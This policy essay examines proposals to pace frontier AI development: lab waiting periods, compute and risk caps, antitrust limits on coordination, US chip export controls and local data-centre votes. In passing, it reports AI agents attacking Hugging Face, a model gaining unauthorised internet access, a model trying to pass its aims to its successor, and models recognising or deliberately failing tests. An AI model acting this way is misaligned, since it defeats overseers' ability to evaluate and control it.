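Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar figure for superintelligence, but they use the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is weak support. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, yet none of these delays comes near the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

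Anthropic's own wait is shorter. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the takeoff, Lifland would expect delays of about two and four weeks to the two milestones, while Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he should stop.

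Nobody outside Anthropic can easily verify the wait either. Safety and security research is exempt from it, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

A legal version could be stricter. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that labs file a hash with an auditor for each checkpoint they want to use. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and a hash is a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a fixed number of days after filing, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the lab could only test that copy or continue training it. The auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. To decide which models must wait, the auditor would compare each with the last model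 that had completed its wait, so that a lab could not escape the rule by making many small improvements.

The lab might still run the new model in secret on chips that the auditor doesn't monitor. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that almost any limit on research has this weakness, including limits that don't mention compute. He would therefore first have labs report how they use their chips and have auditors verify the reports.

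### Four kinds of speed limit

"Pacing" has become a popular idea without an agreed mechanism, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. The most detailed set of options so far is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote it in about a week, after the employees' letter, and calls it tentative.

| Option | What the rule limits | How auditors check it |
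|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work on more capable models, for instance by making labs spend 100% of their compute on serving customers | They track how each lab uses its chips |
| Compute minimums | The research share: at least 70% of compute must serve customers and 25% must go to published safety research | They confirm that the customers are real and that the lab publishes the safety work |
| Older models only | The AI that may help with research, which must have finished training at least nine months earlier | They examine what the lab's models are working on |
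| Risk cap | The estimated risk of catastrophe, for example 1% a month | Independent assessors with employee-level access estimate it |

The AI Futures Project would begin with the pause because it needs the least preparation, then move to the second or third option, and adopt the risk cap once assessors were ready. Some progress would continue during such a pause, since labs could stockpile training data for later and their human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

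The second option leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable, a little less than the 7.7% in Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit on delay. Much AI research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. Requiring labs to publish whatever they do with their safety compute solves this problem. A lab would have little reason to use that compute for capability research, because it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. However, labs may keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to real models. The proposal is to start the minimum at about 5% and raise it once the system works.

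A lab could get around the customer minimum by paying another firm to generate training data with the lab's model and send it back. To prevent this, the proposal would require labs to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A fixed research share causes most of its delay at fairly low levels of capability, while a rule about older models causes more of its delay later, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. That timing is a good argument for the third option, but Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, chose compute for the group's November proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they estimate that a 15% cap on the research share from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

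Competition with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work. On these estimates, a modest slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

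### Capping the risk instead of the speed

Speed is only a proxy for danger. A lab with a well-understood design might safely go faster than a lab with a poorly understood one. A safety-case regime tries to regulate the danger itself. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors study each lab from the inside and estimate the risk that its plans for the coming period will lead to catastrophe. The government averages their estimates, and if the average for a lab exceeds a cap, the lab must change its plans.

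To reduce risk, a lab could delay a training run, pay for closer monitoring, withdraw a model that it had caught trying to pass its own aims to its successor, or switch to a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much compute. Of these, only the delay would help the lab comply with a limit on speed.

The cap of 1% a month comes from the worked example that Gan borrowed, an 18-month race in which the goal is to cut the risk of AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk of a takeover would be 42%, close to the 40% target. But the regime is supposed to make the takeoff longer, and over 30 months the same monthly cap would permit a total risk of 60%. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this. The source of the example calls 1% "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion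 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

It would also be very hard to check whether the assessors were right. If the true risk were 3% a month per company, the three companies would still have about a one-in-five chance of going 18 months without a takeover, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the risk was only 1%. METR's reviewers had a similar doubt about Anthropic's own methods. Assessors also may not get the access they need. Zvi reports that labs promised their embedded evaluators fully employee-like access but have not provided it.

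Under a risk cap, labs would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. Such bias is hard to prove, whereas a compute limit applies to every lab equally and violations leave clearer evidence. The AI Futures Project first described a well-run risk cap as the ideal, but by November it opposed using one now. Lifland prefers caps on research compute to Amodei's plan to block models that lack adequate safeguards, although he agrees that the government should have the power to block them. Given how little anyone can measure, a compute limit looks like a better starting point because it is simpler.

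### Pauses that labs chose

OpenAI paused parts of its model development twice in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it suspended some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI also paused work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

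These pauses cost OpenAI money and gave it time to improve security, but did not settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the researchers who tested Astra found that it recognised about half of their tests, and that they told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

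Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it would wait "for more than a month". Nobody outside the company can confirm the original date, though a false statement to investors would carry legal risks.

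Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, and thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The postponement is so much shorter because dangerous capabilities depend on all the research that leads up to them, and most of that research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, and when the big run starts, it can use better methods and perhaps more chips.

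The 14-day wait is shorter than the six weeks, but it would delay dangerous capabilities for longer if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to every frontier model and prevents researchers from using their best tool. The six weeks could still be useful if Anthropic uses them to prevent theft of the weights, but an estimate of when capabilities arrive won't include that benefit.

### Can a law define AGI well enough to ban it?

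The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, defines the systems it targets by what they can do, such as speed up AI research or keep running when a human tries to switch them off.

Abilities are reasonable to worry about but difficult to legislate on. A ban on systems with any one of these abilities would cover models already on sale, because they speed up AI research. If the ban applied only to systems with all of them, a lab could avoid it by training its model to shut down on request, however powerful the model was otherwise. A court would also have to rely on tests, which a model might recognise and deliberately fail.

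AGI is even harder to define for this purpose. If it means a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, someone has to list that work and decide whether the system must match an average person or an expert. A lab could leave its model bad at one listed task and claim it had not built AGI. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning, as the Supreme Court did with part of a sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A ban on "AGI" that did not define the term would be open to the same challenge.

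A lab learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it, so a ban on development needs a limit that the lab can check beforehand. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would prohibit training with more than 10^24 operations. That limit is clear, but it would have prohibited DeepSeek's V3, which nobody regards as superintelligent.

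A legislature could write an enforceable ban if it accepted a cruder target than AGI. In drug law, Congress lists prohibited substances by name and lets officials add new ones, so no court has to decide what a dangerous drug is in general. An AI law could likewise list prohibited activities, such as training above a certain scale or letting AI run capability research without human review, and let an agency revise the list. Such a law would prohibit some harmless systems and need frequent correction.

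Getting enough votes for a ban is a bigger obstacle than agreeing on definitions. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, President Trump has ruled out a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

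### When slowing down together is illegal

Without a law, labs could try to agree on a pace among themselves. Amodei writes in his first essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation is pending. But he admits that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

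An agreement between AI labs to slow development could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, when it sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled. Although the carmakers had slowed a safety technology and the labs would be slowing a dangerous one, both cases involve rivals agreeing to hold back research.

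Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and told them to take that argument to Congress. Labs that agreed to cap their research shares would be relying on much the same argument.

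Antitrust law allows a lab to slow down on its own and to announce that it has done so. Labs may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can probably share safety tests and information about incidents too, if they leave out prices and product plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research ventures more leniently, and members that notify the government owe only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust lawsuit. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the research members do outside the venture, such as a shared limit on the pace of development.

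Encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust law either. Oil companies accused of fixing prices in the 1930s said that the government had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. A White House agreement on the pace of AI development would have the same defect. Even if the Justice Department promised in writing not to sue, customers and rivals still could.

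The cleanest solution is a statute or a regulator's order that sets the limit, because each lab would then obey the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would need to be narrow, covering research shares or waiting periods but not prices, and it should expire unless Congress renews it.

A president may be able to protect agreements between labs from antitrust claims without waiting for Congress. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies this protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow AI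 development would stretch the law, since the aim would be to produce less of something, and Trump seems unlikely to try. The labs would also remain exposed in Europe, where competition law separately bans such agreements and the Commission would have to judge whether the benefits justified an exception.

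## Control over advanced chips

A lab that wanted to secretly break a limit on research would need thousands of advanced chips that no auditor knew about. Few companies can make these chips. The United States has used that fact for years to hold back China, but not yet to make American labs more careful.

### From lithography machines to the cloud

Making an AI chip, or accelerator, requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced processors, including those of Nvidia, which designs chips but owns no factory that could make them.

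A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data from stacks of memory chips beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Most of the finished AI accelerators go to a few very large buyers. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

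| Step | Dominant firms | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | No extreme ultraviolet machines of its own, probably until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT is about two generations behind |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, with Google and AMD | Huawei's chips are three to four years behind |
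| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which also rent abroad |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why compute is easier to govern than ideas or data. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it fills a building and draws a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and an inspector can calculate the cluster's computing power from their number and known speed. A research idea or a set of model weights has none of these properties, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more for almost nothing.

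Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, though, and developers need fewer of them each year for the same result. A rule aimed only at Nvidia would also miss Google, a leading lab that has its own accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

### Banning and bargaining

Export controls require a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods or technology abroad. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department extended the controls to advanced AI chips in general. Nvidia had until then supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the limits. Commerce tightened the limits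 a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, when China was easing its limits on exports of rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). China then restricted imports of the H20.

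In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip. The US government would inspect each chip on American soil and take 25% of the revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that selling the H200, which was a generation behind Nvidia's best, would slow China's effort to build its own chips without giving away the American lead.

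By May 2026, chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China under the new policy, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, including some from AMD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November, and *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives amounts for individual buyers. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

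But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments. The approved chips would have roughly equalled Huawei's expected output for all of 2026 in computing power, because an H200 is about as fast as an H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute.

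These reversals weaken the policy whichever side of the argument one takes. A Chinese company that can buy American chips this year but may lose access next year still has good reason to support Huawei.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has charged nobody at the company.

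American authorities began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Commerce did not add it to the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. It was the list's first addition in over a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By then, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and no court has tested it.

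Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought blacklisting Megaspeed would do almost nothing. Commerce had left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Commerce replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports Commerce's position, because a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators worldwide.

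The delay is a bigger problem for deterrence than the missing designation. Banned chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price. Suppose a trader buys servers for $100 million and resells them for $150 million. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diverted compute is discovered. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million here, so the expected fine is at most $50 million, equal to the trader's profit. At a resale price of $200 million, smuggling is profitable on average even if the government imposes the maximum fine every time it discovers a sale. A shell company in Southeast Asia may also have no money left by the time anyone fines it. The law also allows up to 20 years in prison, which should worry smugglers more if they live where the United States can have them arrested.

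### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting them in other countries. A 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. The amount China rents is very uncertain, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

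A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. An operator also needs a licence to switch chips it already has to such customers. "Significant" means more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

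That limit is fairly strict for training, but it doesn't rule out everything. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the H100's processing speed. The same run would take about five months on 750 of those chips. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the main American safety laws begin to apply, would take more than ten years. The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, so splitting a training run between sites wouldn't avoid the limit. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to serve customers.

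The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. It exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case.

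Commerce also maintains that large-scale renting has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the department's claims about past rentals contestable. If the claims are correct, companies that relied on the apparent gap in the rules may face penalties.

The rule has its own gap because it controls chip exports but not rental as such. A chip that stays in Texas is not exported, even if a customer abroad rents it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a House-passed bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access.

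### Asking who the customer is

The rental rule depends on customer checks, which banks call "know your customer". A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns the companies that rent its chips, and the exporter has to keep records of those checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The exporter therefore no longer benefits from not asking about the data centre's customers.

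ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that a scheme like this is necessary even if the government doesn't want to block anyone, because without one officials can't know how China is using American compute.

Customers may object to telling a data centre who owns them and what they are training. The high limit reduces the intrusion, since renting 750 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, far more than an individual researcher would spend. But the data centre still has to ask its smaller customers enough questions to notice when several of them belong to the same Chinese parent. The rule also covers customers that train a model on a Chinese company's behalf, so the data centre must ask whom its customers are training models for. The resulting records would be detailed enough to be valuable to a competitor or a spy.

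The licensing rule mainly burdens foreign-owned data centres. Google can send chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian rival has to apply for one and wait. This difference makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also gives local firms and their governments a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

### Checking where a chip is

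Paperwork can be false, so some proposals would test a chip's location directly. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes a design in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there.

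The test can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A chip that never replies could be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so somebody has to go and look. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also put it in another device near the server. Even so, repeated tests would be harder to cheat than a single visit. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes a $120 million order big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

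On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to defend an earlier objection, from an industry group that includes Nvidia, that chip tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. However, an owner may find it easier to tamper with software than with a check built into the chip.

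The location of a server rack reveals little about any person, so a more serious worry is that tracking software could collect other information or give hackers a way in. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025 against building remote "kill switches" into chips. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, which Nvidia denied installing. Checking a chip's location should cost little compared with the chip, which is priced at around $40,000. Following up failed checks will probably cost more, as will losing customers who don't want an American company or its government watching their machines.

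### The bills in the defence act

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence act. They had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The defence act has passed every year for half a century, so the bills will probably become law.

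- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- **The Chip Security Act** would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

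The length of the OVERWATCH ban has changed repeatedly. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January had a two-year ban, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), while Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that made it permanent. The bill as introduced also gave Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so a statutory ban would constrain him much more. Trump already says he doesn't want China to have Blackwells, but he allowed sales of the H200, and a statute would stop him or a successor from offering Blackwell sales as a concession in the next negotiation.

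Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have barred ASML and other companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new version lets them do so with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a large stake in whether Washington grants that permission.

### What the controls have achieved

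Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The controls don't account for the whole difference, because American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Smuggling has offset part of the effect of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, but it relies partly on CNAS's method, so the match is only weak confirmation. Customs records provide separate evidence, since China recorded $3.8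 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, China would have had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

Chinese chipmaking is growing, but from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Each is weaker than an Nvidia H100, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch expects from Nvidia. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These comparisons use the chips' rated speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the gap larger in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training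 of DeepSeek's next model.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. If China's total compute doubled that often, it would take about two years to reach the current American total. Yet ChinaTalk puts Chinese models only six to seven months behind. Chinese labs learn from American ones, rent chips abroad and have become skilled at getting more from their chips. So a policy that halved China's compute might add much less to the American lead than one would expect from the hardware figures. It could still greatly reduce how many AI agents China can run at once, which depends more directly on the number of chips.

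### Caution or speed

None of these controls makes an American lab more careful. The chairmen of two House committees credit them with strengthening America's advantage in "the AI Arms Race" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). A lab could use a longer lead over China for testing, but if domestic rivals are a few weeks behind, it is more likely to use that lead to stay ahead of them.

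The case for chip controls as a safety measure is that they give American labs time to be cautious by extending their lead over China. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period might use up two to five months of that lead. A lead of six or seven months could cover this, while a lead of three months might not. A longer lead also weakens the objection that China would catch up. But the lead is only useful for safety if Congress also passes a rule that binds the American labs.

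Controls might also speed up China's effort to make its own advanced chips. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the restrictions. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, replies that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's figures support McGuire's forecast for this decade. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the first controls on AI chips, so it would have wanted its own suppliers anyway, though the controls probably made it want them sooner.

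Fear of exclusion could affect the race to AGI as well as the race to make chips. In Tan's model, the less a player expects to get for coming second, the sooner it deploys AGI. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States intends to keep all the gains from AGI, they have more reason to deploy a risky system as soon as they have one. But chip controls also delay China's getting such a system, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that scarce resources can make AGI more dangerous when it arrives, which is another reason to doubt whether controls reduce the overall risk.

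The two governments could reduce that fear by agreeing on a common limit, and each would then want to count the other's chips. Location checks and customer records, which Congress wants for catching smugglers, would also help with that count. They would work better on Nvidia's chips than on Huawei's, because Huawei has no reason to let Americans monitor its products. A total ban on sales to China would therefore remove some of the means of checking a later agreement. Selling China a limited number of older, trackable chips would preserve those means but shorten the American lead.

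## Data centres, electricity and local consent

A lab with chips still needs a site where it can power and cool them. A developer secured one very quickly in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. The council approved a $3 billion, 280-megawatt AI campus in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of it, and construction began the same month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). HeadTopics' *Voters Reject Data Center Restrictions in Harwood Amid National Backlash* (2026) reports that the campus should reach full capacity in 2027.

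A 280-megawatt campus could train a frontier model. If an H100 chip and its share of the cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, the campus could run 200,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

Most large sites take longer, usually because of electricity. Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on how long new power plants wait, and Ryan McEntush of the venture firm a16z on how long a large data centre takes to connect to the grid.

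| What the site needs | How long it can take | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Weeks in a willing town, years in a divided one | Councils and local voters |
| Full grid connection | 5 to 10 years | Utilities, grid operators and state regulators |
| A new power plant on the grid | More than 5 years from the connection request | The same bodies, plus environmental agencies |
| Water | Varies with the local supply | City water systems and state agencies |
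| Environmental permits | Months to several years | State and federal agencies |
| Construction | About 2 years in Harwood | Few officials, once the project has its permits |

Developers can work on several of these steps at once, so a rule delays a site only if it affects the slowest one. A six-month zoning moratorium may not delay a project that has to wait five years for a grid connection.

A developer can avoid relying on the public grid by building its own power plant "behind the meter". Goldman Sachs expects such plants to supply a quarter of all data centres by 2030. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus supercomputer running in Memphis within 122 days in 2024, partly by using gas turbines and an old factory. Its successor, Colossus 2, drew criticism for running 59 turbines without permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*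 (2026). If a developer with its own plant waits for permission, local consent may become the slowest step.

### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, where about three quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures.

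Margins in the local votes on data centres were large, averaging 49 percentage points (Trish 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*). But most of the places were small, and all the measures together drew only about 266,000 votes (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). Some measures were also only advisory, including nine of the 38 listed in September (Byrne 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*).

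The national exit poll may matter more to Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that NBC found 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. About two thirds of those voters were Democrats. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about electricity bills and how many about superintelligence.

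### Three local measures

In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters backed a charter amendment that bans data centres larger than 25 megawatts. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that the ban blocks the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre. The ban also puts in doubt a 250-megawatt facility that Prologis is already building. The city had promised residents a year without its general property tax, 30% off YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for schools.

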